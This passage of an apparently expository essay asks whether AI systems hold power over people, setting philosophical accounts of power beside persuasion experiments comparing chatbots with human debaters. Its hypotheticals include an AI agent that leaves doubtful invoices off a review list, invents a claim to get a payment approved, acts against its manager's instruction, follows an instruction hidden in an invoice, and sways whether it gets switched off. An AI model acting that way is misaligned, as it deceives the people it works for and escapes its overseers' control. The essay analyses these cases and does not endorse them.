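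In *Is Power Noumenal in Nature?* (2020), the philosopher Thomas Besch presents a case that is harder for Forst because it involves power over people rather than trees or software. In "Secret Curfew", someone wants to keep all the villagers off the streets after midnight without their knowing it. He could convince each of them to stay at home, but instead he drugs the water supply, and at midnight they are all in bed asleep. He has given them no reason to stay at home, and sleeping people don't act on reasons anyway. Besch finds it implausible to call this mere force, and points out that the man would have had less power if he had needed to convince people.

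The case is one part of a longer argument that Forst's claim is either trivial or false, depending on how one reads it:

- If power works through reasons merely because it affects people's minds or motives, so do strawberries, since their taste gives people a reason to eat more.
- If it works by giving people reasons in discussion, the claim is false, because a gunman doesn't need to discuss anything.
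- If it works by any means that gets people to act intentionally as the powerful party wishes, the gunman fits, but the drugged villagers do not.

The disabled "hold" button in the payment software is a similar case, because the agent decides the outcome of the clerk's work without giving her any reason. Besch's example makes it hard to deny that this can be power over her, although Forst can still say that it works differently from persuasion.

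Heysse (2024), in *Power and normativity*, also gives up Forst's definition, but with a different argument. He uses the philosopher Donald Davidson's theory of action to clarify what Forst means, and finds that it leads to a different understanding of force and violence from Forst's. He then endorses a definition similar to Dahl's.

The second worry, about whether power rests on reasons, concerns housing in the United States. In an article that Haugaard and Kettner summarise, the political theorist Clarissa Hayward argues that openly racist ideas produced rules for mortgages and insurance that survived after those ideas were no longer respectable. Buyers then chose homes according to the loans and insurance they could get, which kept neighbourhoods segregated without buyers needing any racist reason. Hayward concludes that power can bypass people's thinking. Forst answers that the buyers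 still had reasons, such as believing that nobody could change the rules or wanting a good school for their children.

If he is right, controlling a machine gives power more often than his tank example suggests. Someone who secretly rewrote the rules in a bank's lending software would send no message to anyone, but borrowers would respond to the new rules and might move to another town because of them.

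The social theorist Steven Lukes (2018), in *Noumenal power*, objects that Forst overstates the role of reasoning. He agrees that power is a relation between agents. But he argues that people can secure compliance without intentionally exercising power in countless ways, many of which work without the other person's awareness. They can keep the other person from considering a thought at all, which Lukes calls occlusion, or send signals that only mimic reasons.

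Forst responds by distinguishing having power from exercising it. A bureaucrat whose staff obey out of deference has power even if he is unaware of their deference, but he exercises it only if he knowingly relies on that deference. People also don't have to know where their reasons came from. Someone taught to hate by fascist propaganda knows what he hates and why, though he may not understand his deeper motives.

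On this reading, almost any way of influencing a person's mind can be an exercise of power. Forst includes lies, fake news and emotional manipulation, and even the way the husband in Theodor Fontane's novel *Effi Briest* disciplines his wife by making her afraid of ghosts. A chatbot that frightened or flattered its users into doing something would therefore be exercising power as much as one that argued with them, provided that the effect was intentional.

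### Lukes: three dimensions, and a doubt about good arguments

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes distinguishes three dimensions of power. The first, which Dahl studied, concerns who gets their way when people openly disagree about a decision. The second, which the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described in 1962, is the ability to keep an issue from coming up for decision. Lukes added the third, which is the ability to shape what people believe and want, so that they comply without having a complaint to raise.

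According to Haugaard and Kettner, researchers who used Dahl's definition focused on decisions, which made the United States look pluralist and democratic. It looked less democratic once researchers also asked which issues never came up and why some people never objected.

An AI agent in the accounts department might have power in all three dimensions. It has the first if the clerk wants to hold a payment, the agent argues for paying, and the payment goes through. It has the second if it prepares the list of invoices for the weekly review and leaves the doubtful ones off. It has the third if, over several months, it brings the clerk to believe that checking invoices is a waste of her time, although she will lose her job when a fraud comes to light. Only the first involves an open argument, so someone who looked only for open arguments would miss most of the agent's power.

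In Lukes's 1974 book, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. As Forst notes, Lukes later accepted that this describes domination, which is only one kind of power, and that power over others can be compatible with their dignity. A doctor who gets a reluctant patient to take medicine would be an example of such compatible power.

In the book, Lukes is also unsure whether rational persuasion, meaning persuasion by good reasons, is power. He is inclined to say both that it is and that it is not. It looks like power because A changes what B thinks or does. But B accepts A's reasons freely, so the reasons, or B's acceptance of them, seem to be responsible for the change rather than A.

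Suppose the agent shows the clerk a genuine contract and delivery note, and she reads them and approves the payment. She would have done the same if a colleague had shown them to her or she had found them in a drawer. On the sceptical half of Lukes's answer, the documents convinced her and the agent only delivered them. On this view, an AI system that persuaded people only in this way would have no power over them, even if there were millions of them, though it would still have power to bring about whatever they then did.

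If the contract is forged, the doubt disappears. There is no real contract to explain why the clerk changed her mind, and she would have rejected the document had she known it was fake, so whoever deceived her is responsible. If she also loses her job over the payment, the case meets even the strict definition of 1974.

A good deal of persuasion falls between these two cases. The contract and the delivery note might both be genuine, while the agent leaves out that the same supplier has overcharged twice before. Everything the agent says is true, but it has kept a relevant thought out of the clerk's mind, which Lukes calls occlusion, and withheld information to steer her, which Forst counts as power. So a persuader who says only true things may still have power. Since every adviser has to leave something out, a fairer test is whether the persuader left out anything the listener would have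 wanted to know before deciding.

Forst does not share Lukes's doubt that honest persuasion is an exercise of power. He thinks that a good teacher whose word he trusts exercises power over him if she wants him to accept what she tells him. Forst says Lukes denies this because Lukes still models power on domination. The teacher is a better example for Forst than the contract. A pupil who takes her word for something has not weighed her reasons, and may not know what they are, so it is harder to attribute the pupil's belief to those reasons. The same is true of someone who accepts a chatbot's answer without checking it because its earlier answers were right. Lukes's doubt therefore applies only to honest persuaders whose listeners think the matter through for themselves.

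### Arendt: power belongs to a group

Hannah Arendt, a German-born American political theorist, excludes much more. In her essay *On Violence* (1970), she complains that political scientists treat several words as synonyms, and she defines each one separately.

- **Power** is the human ability to act together. It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group keeps together.
- **Strength** belongs to a single person or thing. The strongest individual can still lose to a large enough number of people acting together.
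- **Force** is the energy that physical or social movements release, as in the forces of nature or the force of circumstances.
- **Violence** relies on implements, such as weapons, which multiply natural strength.

According to Arendt, saying that a prime minister is in power means that a certain number of people have empowered him to act in their name. If that group breaks up, his power vanishes.

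On Arendt's account, an AI agent that persuades a clerk has influence, and its skill with words is a kind of strength, but it has no power. A human fraudster who persuaded the clerk in person would be in the same position, so the account doesn't support the idea that the agent lacks power because it lacks a body. Persuading many people separately doesn't give an AI system power either. In the imaginary election where a system wins over 5,000 voters, they change the result, but they have not acted together, because each changes sides separately and may never hear of the others.

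A persuader could come closer to power by organising people. If a chatbot convinced a factory's workers to go on strike together, the strikers would have power in Arendt's sense. The chatbot could speak for them only as long as they wanted it to act in their name.

In her scheme, breaking into the payment software is closest to violence, because the intruder uses a tool to get what it wants without anyone's agreement. The comparison is weak, since she is thinking of weapons and injured people. She argues that even a tyrant needs people who are willing to use the weapons for him, but allows that robot soldiers could change this by letting one person destroy whomever he liked at the push of a button. By her definition, he would still have no power, despite his enormous means of violence.

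Forst agrees with Arendt that a government's power is more than its weapons, since soldiers may refuse to shoot, but he thinks she separates power too sharply from violence and force. He would not reserve the word for something wholly good or wholly bad, because power can constrain people as well as liberate them. Ordinary usage supports him. Few people would deny that a blackmailer who makes a minister resign has power over the minister, even if the blackmailer acts alone. Arendt's account is more convincing as an explanation of why a lone persuader's position is fragile than as a reason to deny that the persuader has power.

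### Foucault: whose body matters

The French philosopher Michel Foucault's work on power and the body is about the bodies of people subject to power, so it doesn't support the everyday objection that AI systems need bodies to have power, though it can seem to. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he describes how armies, schools and prisons trained people to stand, move and keep to a timetable. One of his main examples is the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed around a central watchtower. The prisoners, who have to be in their cells, can't see whether anyone is inside the tower, so they behave as if someone always were, even when no guard is there. Foucault remarks that almost anybody could operate the Panopticon.

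Similarly, software that timed warehouse workers between parcels would affect how fast they walked and when they rested, even though it had no body.

Scholars disagree about how power acts on the body in Foucault's work. The philosopher Amy Allen, whom Forst quotes, interprets him as saying that power imprints itself "directly on the bodies and affective investments" of people. Forst disagrees, and reads Foucault as saying that people discipline their bodies by adopting certain categories and supposed truths about themselves, such as ideas of what is normal. If Allen is right, power can work on people without first changing what they think. Neither interpretation requires the party exercising the power to have a body.

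Foucault also wrote about a form of power that needs little more than conversation. He called it pastoral power, after the priest who cares for a congregation. Forst quotes him as saying that nobody can exercise it "without knowing the inside of people's minds" and getting them to reveal their innermost secrets. A chatbot to which people confided their fears and ambitions would have some of this knowledge, but it would also need to be able to direct their consciences, which takes more than listening.

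Hacking fits Foucault's view less well. In *The Subject and Power*, he holds that people exercise power "only over free subjects, and only insofar as they are 'free'", and he distinguishes power over people from the ability to change or destroy things, which he calls a capacity. Control of payment software is a capacity in this sense until it begins to shape what the clerk and her colleagues do.

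Every entry in the table would be the same for a human who did these things from a laptop. The entry for Lukes on hacking has two parts because his definition changed. Stealing a company's money harms the owners' interests, which satisfies his 1974 definition, but his article on Forst treats power as the capacity to secure compliance.

| Account | Persuasion with true facts | Manipulation | Hacking a machine |
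|---|---|---|---|
| Forst | Yes, if intended | Yes, if intended | Only if it changes people's reasons as intended |
| Gilabert | Yes, if intended | Yes, if intended | Yes, if intended |
| Lukes | Doubtful | Yes | In 1974, if it harms people's interests; later, if it secures their compliance |
| Arendt | No, unless people act together | No, unless people act together | No, it is closer to violence |
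| Foucault | Yes, if it guides what free people do | Yes, if it guides what free people do | Only if it shapes what people do |

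## Whether the AI system or the people behind it hold the power

Suppose one of the broader definitions is right, and somebody exercised power when the AI agent talked the accounts clerk into approving the payment. It could have been the developer, who trained the model and decided what it would refuse to do. It could also have been the deployer, here the clerk's company, which connected the model to the email system, or the user, perhaps a sales manager, who told it to get the invoice paid. It could have been the agent itself, which chose the words. Or perhaps nobody had power over the clerk, and the message misled her as a road sign pointing the wrong way would.

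Two people can agree on every fact about the email and still disagree about who had the power, because they differ on what a holder of power must be like.

### Lazar's three conditions

Lazar proposes a rough test. One party very likely has power over another if:

- it can make a substantial difference to the other party;
- it could act differently from the way it does; and
- nobody else effectively controls it.

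By this test, a program that only applies its authors' rules is a tool, and the people it affects are subject to the power of whoever put it in place. Lazar thinks the system itself may exercise power when its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for its designers and deployers to control. He considers dialogue agents such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users.

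He does not check chatbots against each condition, and some conditions are harder to meet than others. A chatbot can substantially affect a user who asks it whether to stop taking a medicine. Whether the chatbot could have done otherwise depends on what "could have done otherwise" means. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, but a roulette wheel can also land on different numbers. The chatbot's answer also depends on what the user tells it, which matters more than the randomness. The answer might have been different if she had mentioned she was pregnant.

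The control condition is the one chatbots may not meet. Developers shape a chatbot's general tendencies in training, give it standing instructions, filter its output and can withdraw it, but they don't choose its individual answers and never see most of them. If effective control means being able to stop or change the system, developers have it and chatbots fail the condition. A minister whom the head of government can dismiss would fail for the same reason. If effective control means deciding each particular effect, chatbots pass easily because developers don't do this, but a lottery machine also passes, since its owner doesn't choose who wins.

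On a more useful reading, a person controls a kind of effect if he can foresee it and adjust the system to produce more or less of it. People can then control some of a chatbot's effects and not others. Lazar describes how OpenAI and other companies make their models refuse certain requests, such as those for images of a celebrity's face, and says that in doing so the companies use the models to govern users. A chatbot that refuses such a request is the company's tool. But if, after a long conversation that no employee has read, a chatbot advises a user to leave her husband, the company may not have foreseen the advice or had any view about it.

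Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a reason to expect many unforeseen effects. Anything GPT-4 does might be due to its training data, one of several later stages of training, or the software around it, and nobody can predict which new abilities will appear as models get larger. But people can control what they don't understand. Brewers controlled fermentation for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was. A company that noticed its chatbot pushing users towards one political party might be able to retrain it without finding the cause. If the company left the chatbot as it was, the push would then be the company's choice. Nobody would have effective control over the push until somebody noticed it.

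Chatbots therefore meet the control condition for some of their effects on users, which is less than Lazar claims for them.

### Whether power requires intention

The American philosopher John Searle sets a stricter requirement. According to Loddo's *The Background Power in Searle's Social Ontology*, Searle defines power as the ability to make people do things, willingly or not, and holds that nobody exercises power without intentionality. Intentionality is the way thoughts are about things, as an intention to get an invoice paid is about the invoice. Searle argued in his 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality. If he is right on both points, an AI agent could not exercise power.

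Loddo also requires that we be able to name the person who has the power, the person subject to it, and the particular thing the one can make the other do. He explains that he wanted to avoid the idea, which he found in Foucault, of power as a force that is everywhere.

Loddo raises a difficulty for the requirement of intention with the example of a man who bursts out laughing at someone behaving oddly. He can't help it, but the other person feels rebuked and stops. The laugh works as a punishment for breaking a social norm, although the man did not intend to punish anybody. Loddo describes him as an involuntary instrument of power rather than someone who exercises it. A chatbot that responded coolly to a user's plan to leave his job and join a commune might be in the same position. It could be passing on the attitudes of the people who wrote its training text without its developer intending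 this or even knowing about it. By Searle's standard, this might be influence without power, since it would be hard to say exactly who had power over the user.

Gilabert limits power to what agents can do as agents. This excludes water's power to dissolve sugar, and also some powers that people have, such as displacing water by accidentally falling into a pond. An AI system's influence on people might likewise be real and predictable without being something the system does. Gilabert's reason for the limit is practical. He wants a concept of power that helps people work out what difference agents can and should make, a question it would be pointless to ask about water.

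Someone who thinks that AI systems hold power can accept this restriction without claiming that the systems are conscious. Gilabert says in a footnote that the choices and intentions behind power need not be conscious, and Lazar says that a system can exercise power without being sentient or a moral agent. They can then treat intention as a pattern of behaviour in which a system chooses steps that lead to an outcome and changes them when something gets in the way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point when he argued that the best way to predict a chess computer's moves is to suppose that it wants to win. An agent would show the same pattern if it tried a second argument after the clerk rejected the first, and then wrote to her supervisor.

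One objection to inferring intentions from goal-directed behaviour is that a thermostat also takes steps to keep a room at 20 degrees. A defender of the inference can answer that some systems are more flexible than others and that a thermostat has almost no flexibility. It is harder to show that the goal belongs to the system. A chatbot may argue for higher taxes with one user and against them with another because each asked it to. It pursues both goals skilfully, but they are the users' goals. A goal that it kept pursuing when its instructions changed would be better evidence that it had an intention of its own.

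The defender can also point to organisations. Gilabert allows that trade unions, political parties and states hold power, though few people believe that a trade union is itself conscious. But a union's decisions come from members who have intentions, and an AI system has no members. The comparison shows that a holder of power need not be a single conscious being, but not that power can exist without any conscious beings.

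### Mistaking a resource, or its use, for power

Peter Morriss, whose definition of power as ability appeared earlier, names two mistakes about power, and people make both of them about AI.

The vehicle fallacy is mistaking a resource for the power it might give. The United States had far more weapons than North Vietnam but did not achieve its aims in the war. Skill at persuasion and a password to the payment software are also resources. An agent with both has no power over the clerk's payments if she never reads its emails and the bank checks every transfer. A company that owns the world's most persuasive chatbot has no power over voters who won't talk to it. Gilabert avoids the mistake by asking separately who holds a power and what resources they use, and he lists knowledge and skill in argument among the resources. Hobbes's definition equates power with a person's means, so it is open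 to Morriss's charge of committing the fallacy.

The political scientist Keith Dowding replies that reducing power to resources is not a fallacy if one measures the resources relative to other people's. The clerk has resources too. In an interview with Boag, Dowding mentions a bullied schoolchild who stays stubborn until the bully gives up, and calls the stubbornness "a sort of power resource". A clerk who refuses to discuss invoices by email has a similar resource.

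The exercise fallacy is the mistake of equating power with its use. An American president who never vetoes a bill still has the power to do so, and Congress may write its bills with that in mind. Similarly, an AI agent that has followed every instruction might be able to get its way despite them, and no one could tell this from its record.

A party that exercises power may be exercising someone else's. An ambassador who delivers a threat, for example, is exercising her government's power and may have little of her own. Lazar says that chatbots exercise power over their users, but he defines the wider class of systems they belong to as ones "used to exercise power over us", which suggests that somebody else is using them.

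### Power and luck

People and machines may also get what they want because others wanted it anyway. The British political theorist Brian Barry distinguished this kind of luck from power, in definitions quoted and discussed in *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005). He defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" and decisiveness as how much that probability rises if you do try. Actors have more power when they are decisive against a wider range of opposing preferences. For example, if the United States happens to want what Mexico wants more often than what Costa Rica wants, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not therefore more powerful.

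Suppose a committee of five chooses a supplier by majority vote, and an AI assistant recommends a firm called Northern. One version of the assistant can change one member's mind and another can change three.

| Members who already favour Northern | Assistant that can change one mind | Assistant that can change three minds |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 or 5 | Lucky | Lucky |
| 2 | Decisive | Decisive |
| 1 | Fails | Decisive |
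| 0 | Fails | Decisive |

The assistant that can change three minds is more powerful because it can turn any losing vote into a winning one. The other can do so only when Northern is one vote short. But if at least three members always favour Northern, the committee will follow either assistant's advice every time, so their records will look the same.

Companies train many AI systems to give people what they want, so a system's success in getting its recommendations accepted could be mostly luck in Barry's sense. To find out how much power it has, somebody would have to see what happens when it recommends things people oppose.

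Lukes and Haglund also discuss Dowding's idea of systematic luck, in which groups get what they want without having to act because of how society is structured. His main example is capitalists, who seldom need to intervene because governments facing elections avoid moving to a socialist economy. Dowding says luck can be distinguished from power by seeing whether a group can respond when someone challenges its interests.

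Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians merely by carrying on business as usual, because a government's chances of re-election depend on how businesses behave. They also doubt that chance alone can explain why outcomes keep matching one group's interests. Past political choices gave capitalists more power in some countries than in others, and calling the result luck obscures those choices. In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, Dowding (2003) defends the idea of systematic luck against Barry's criticism.

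Similar luck could keep an AI system in place. Suppose a hospital depends so much on its scheduling system that no manager ever proposes to replace it. The system stays without having persuaded anybody. On Dowding's test, it has power only if it could act against such a proposal. Lukes and Haglund's objection suggests looking at how the dependence arose. If the supplier made the hospital's records hard to move to another system, the supplier has gained power over the hospital through the software.

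### The case for developers, deployers and suppliers

The rival view is that people hold the power in every such case. Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, defends it with the psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi's account of dependence. X depends on Y when X needs Y to do something to reach a goal, and this gives Y power over X. A loan applicant can't approve her own loan, so she depends on the bank. If the bank uses software to score applicants, she also depends on the people who built the software and chose its acceptable error rates.

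One objection is that so many people work on such a system that no individual has enough influence to have power. Maas replies that they have power collectively. But the applicant also depends on the software, so the same account might seem to give the software power over her. Maas argues that she ultimately depends on people, because they influence how the software behaves. This argument holds only to the extent that they do influence it, so Lazar's control condition matters here too.

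Sometimes it is easy to identify the person with influence. Lazar discusses COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts use it in bail decisions. Previously, an individual could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive can do so by telling the engineers to use one definition of fairness instead of another. This case meets Searle's requirement that one can say who has power, over whom, and to do what.

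*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of people who could gain power from persuasive AI. The first is those who can most easily obtain and use the best systems, such as large companies, political campaigns and states, which could use them to replace the professional persuaders they now employ. The second is the suppliers of those systems, who could gain power even if everybody had equal access. For example, if both campaigns in a referendum rented the same chatbot, its supplier could decide a close vote by training it to argue fluently for one side and to keep adding caveats for the other.

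The supplier argument assumes the campaigns have no good alternative. If they could switch to another company's model, or run their own, the supplier would lose most of its leverage. The paper's experiments measured persuasion, not who gained from it, so they did not test this argument. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the opposite possibility, that cheap persuasion would help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Power would then be spread more widely, but people would still hold it.

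Another answer is that the power belongs to the whole arrangement of people and machines. In the discussion paper *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) argue that AI allows organisations to forecast events and act on them before anyone makes a visible decision. For example, software might rank the cases in an investigator's queue. They attribute this power to the combination of data, models, hardware, human routines and rules. This explains well how such outcomes come about, but makes it hard to say who could have acted differently. To find out who is accountable, they ask who set the system's objectives, chose its data, fixed the thresholds for action and designed the means of overriding it. In most organisations, specific people would have made these choices.

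### Domination

What is wrong with the power also depends on who holds it. Philosophers in the republican tradition of thought about freedom, such as Philip Pettit, are concerned with domination, or being subject to a superior power that nobody holds to account. Maas explains that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator because he could change his behaviour tomorrow and his subjects could do nothing about it.

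Someone who asks one chatbot for advice about her health, job and marriage is subject to domination by the company behind it if the company can change that advice without telling her and she has no way to object. This is true even if the company has treated her well so far. Maas says that the degree of domination depends on how dependent a person is, how far the other party's power reaches, and how arbitrarily that party can use it. The user would be less dominated if she compared several chatbots' answers, or if independent auditors checked what the company did.

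Lazar defines liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it, whereas republicans want to eliminate the very possibility of interference. On Lazar's definition, a company that was very unlikely to abuse its position would threaten the user's liberty less. He still thinks that power needs justifying even when its holder uses it well, and that people governed by computer systems must be able to find out whether the power over them is legitimate.

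Maas and Lazar draw different conclusions from AI systems' ability to learn. Maas argues that learning makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what the systems do, so developers and deployers have power without accountability. Lazar takes learning as a reason to think the system itself may hold power. Both could be right, about different things. Developers who can't foresee or adjust a particular effect have little power over it, but they still decide whether to release or withdraw the system, and perhaps nobody holds them to account for either decision.

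### A scripted bot, an obedient agent and a disobedient one

An electricity company's program sends a customer a threat to cut off her supply when her bill is 30 days late, and she pays. The threat affects her substantially, but the company holds the power, because it controls the program and the program can't act otherwise. Suppose the company then closes, and the program keeps sending threats from a forgotten server. Nobody controls it now, but it still can't act otherwise, so it hasn't acquired any power, and the customers who keep paying are under nobody's power. Lukes and Haglund report that Dowding warns against assuming that whenever people are powerless, some powerful person must be stopping them from getting what they want.

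A person who instructs an AI agent can have power over the result without controlling how the agent achieves it. Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to get an invoice paid, and it persuades a clerk by writing that her colleagues are waiting for the goods. The power to get the invoice paid is the manager's, because the agent would have dropped the matter if he had told it to. But he did not choose the argument. If no colleagues were waiting, and he did not know or expect that the agent would make this up, he had no control over the clerk's false belief.

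We can separate the manager's contribution from the agent's by imagining a change to the instruction or the agent, one at a time. The payment depends mainly on the instruction, and the lie depends mainly on the agent. On Lazar's conditions, the agent may hold power over what the clerk believes, while the manager holds power over whether the clerk pays. Searle would deny that the agent has even this power over belief, because in his view it intends nothing.

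Now suppose the manager tells the agent to leave the invoice alone because the supplier is under investigation, but the agent emails the clerk anyway and gets the invoice paid. Some real agents have also acted against instructions. The agent has affected her, it could have followed the instruction, and nobody had effective control over what it did. This meets all three of Lazar's conditions, but two other explanations could still undermine the conclusion that the agent held power.

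The agent may have malfunctioned. A van whose brakes fail also escapes its driver's control, and nobody thinks the van has power over the people it hits. This explanation would be less likely if the agent had kept working towards the payment, for example by finding a new argument each time the clerk refused. Alternatively, the agent may have been obeying somebody else. If the supplier had hidden an instruction in the invoice and the agent had followed it, the supplier would hold the power.

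If neither explanation fits, it is hard to argue that the agent was only a tool, because no person wanted this payment or controlled the agent that obtained it. Its developer and the company might still be responsible, as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite, but responsibility for an effect is different from power over it. Someone who thinks power requires conscious intention can say that nobody had power over the clerk. That view is consistent, but it implies that a party can repeatedly overcome her resistance, against the wishes of everyone else involved, without having power over her.

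The agent's power would be slight if the manager noticed the payment an hour later, reversed it and closed the agent's email account. It would be greater if the agent could persuade him not to. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the concern that AI systems with unintended objectives could influence the judgement of the people who audit them. The manager could still switch the agent off, and would seem to be in control, but the agent would influence whether he did.

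## Experiments on how well AI systems persuade and manipulate

Researchers have measured how far AI systems can move people's opinions in a typed conversation, and sometimes whether those people then sign something or give money. Nobody has tested whether an AI agent could talk a manager out of switching it off.

In most of these randomised experiments, people rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a chat. Some chat with an AI system that argues for the statement, and the comparison group chats about something unrelated, such as recycling. An effect of 5 percentage points (pp) means that people who heard the arguments ended up agreeing with the statement 5 points more, on average, than the comparison group.

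### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, which left them less room to pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

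The first three experiments concerned ten positions on British policy. The AI systems were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had instructions to argue from facts. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were typing to a person or a program. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders had several advantages. The "selected laypeople" were the top tenth or so of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in these three groups could win up to £1,000.

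| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, the researchers made 318 estimates of individual human persuaders' effects. Even the highest, 9.9 percentage points, was below the AI systems' average of 13.9. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

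The coaching in the last row took two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance.

Text chat suits a language model better than it suits a canvasser, who may be more used to talking than typing. The platform also stopped people from pasting prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues had reasons for both rules, such as keeping out AI-written text, but a campaign worker outside the experiment would not have to follow them. The results are strong evidence about text chats between strangers, but much weaker evidence about conversations in a doctor's office or a courtroom.

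### Why more claims persuaded more people

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. Normally it wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI systems write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about 92 seconds before replying. The difference between this slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) from −1.7 to 1.6.

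Hackenburg and colleagues explain the lead by claim density, the number of statements in a conversation that somebody could look up and check. The fast AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. They fitted the effect to the logarithm of the number of claims, so that, for some constants a and b,

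effect = a + b × log₂(number of claims)

and every doubling of the claims adds the same amount, b. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. The fast AI was 4.2 pp more persuasive than the slow one, so these two groups alone would put b at about 2.6 pp. At that rate, 12 more claims would add 2.6 pp to a conversation that already had 12, but only about 0.4 pp to one that had 100.

One weakness of this account is that slowing the AI changed speed, length and the number of claims all at once, and people also enjoyed those conversations less and felt less understood. The coached debaters also do not fit the formula well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they made between four and five, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Either a claim persuades more when a person makes it, or good debaters do something else that works.

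An earlier study gives firmer evidence that facts help. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults who talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly chose which persuasion strategy each model should use. Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques well regarded by campaigners, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that instruction alone. Reading a 200-word message from the same model moved opinions by about 7 pp, roughly 3 pp less than a conversation did.

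The same study compared ways developers could make a model more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points in persuasive effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a program that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with one version of GPT-4o, which suggests that persuasive AI may not stay limited to a few large companies.

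Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 percentage points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Other researchers have reported larger effects from matching messages to personality, so how much tailoring helps is still an open question, but it can't explain the results above.

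Whether the claims were true made little difference. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. A persuader's share of false claims barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information in 2025, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. Pushing a model to make many claims also tends to make those claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions, but 62% of the time when told to use information.

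Lukes doubted that persuasion by good reasons is power, because the listener accepts the reasons freely and they, rather than the persuader, seem to change the listener's mind. That doubt is hard to apply to listeners who accept false claims about as readily as true ones.

### How much was left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to everybody they had tried to persuade. Of the people in the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the same positions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

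A headline about AI beating world-champion debaters describes the effect minutes after a conversation. Ten months later, the AI was still 1.5 percentage points ahead of the humans, but about six-sevenths of its effect was gone. The typical person who had talked to the AI was within two points of where they would have been if they had discussed something else.

About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, its participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to the same charity. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on what they gave. The AI's estimated advantage over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a small lasting advantage remains possible.

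More of the effect remained in shorter follow-ups. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study retained between 36% and 42% of the original change. That study involved different people and older models, so the two results can't be joined into a single curve, but both suggest that much of the effect disappears early.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect detectable after months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. That argument is fair for the 1.9 percentage points that remained, but weaker for the 11 that disappeared, since politeness towards a chat partner would also have worn off by the following year. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, though people who had talked to AI and people who had talked to humans returned for it at similar rates.

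How much the decay matters depends on what the persuader wants. If an AI agent talks an accounts clerk into approving a payment, the money has gone by the time she changes her mind. A campaign that reaches voters the night before an election could also benefit from most of the immediate effect. Someone who needs people to stay persuaded would have to keep talking to them, and these experiments do not show whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect or only restore what has faded. French and Raven excluded momentary influence from their definition of power, so they would probably not have counted the effect of a single chat as power.

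### Voters before real elections

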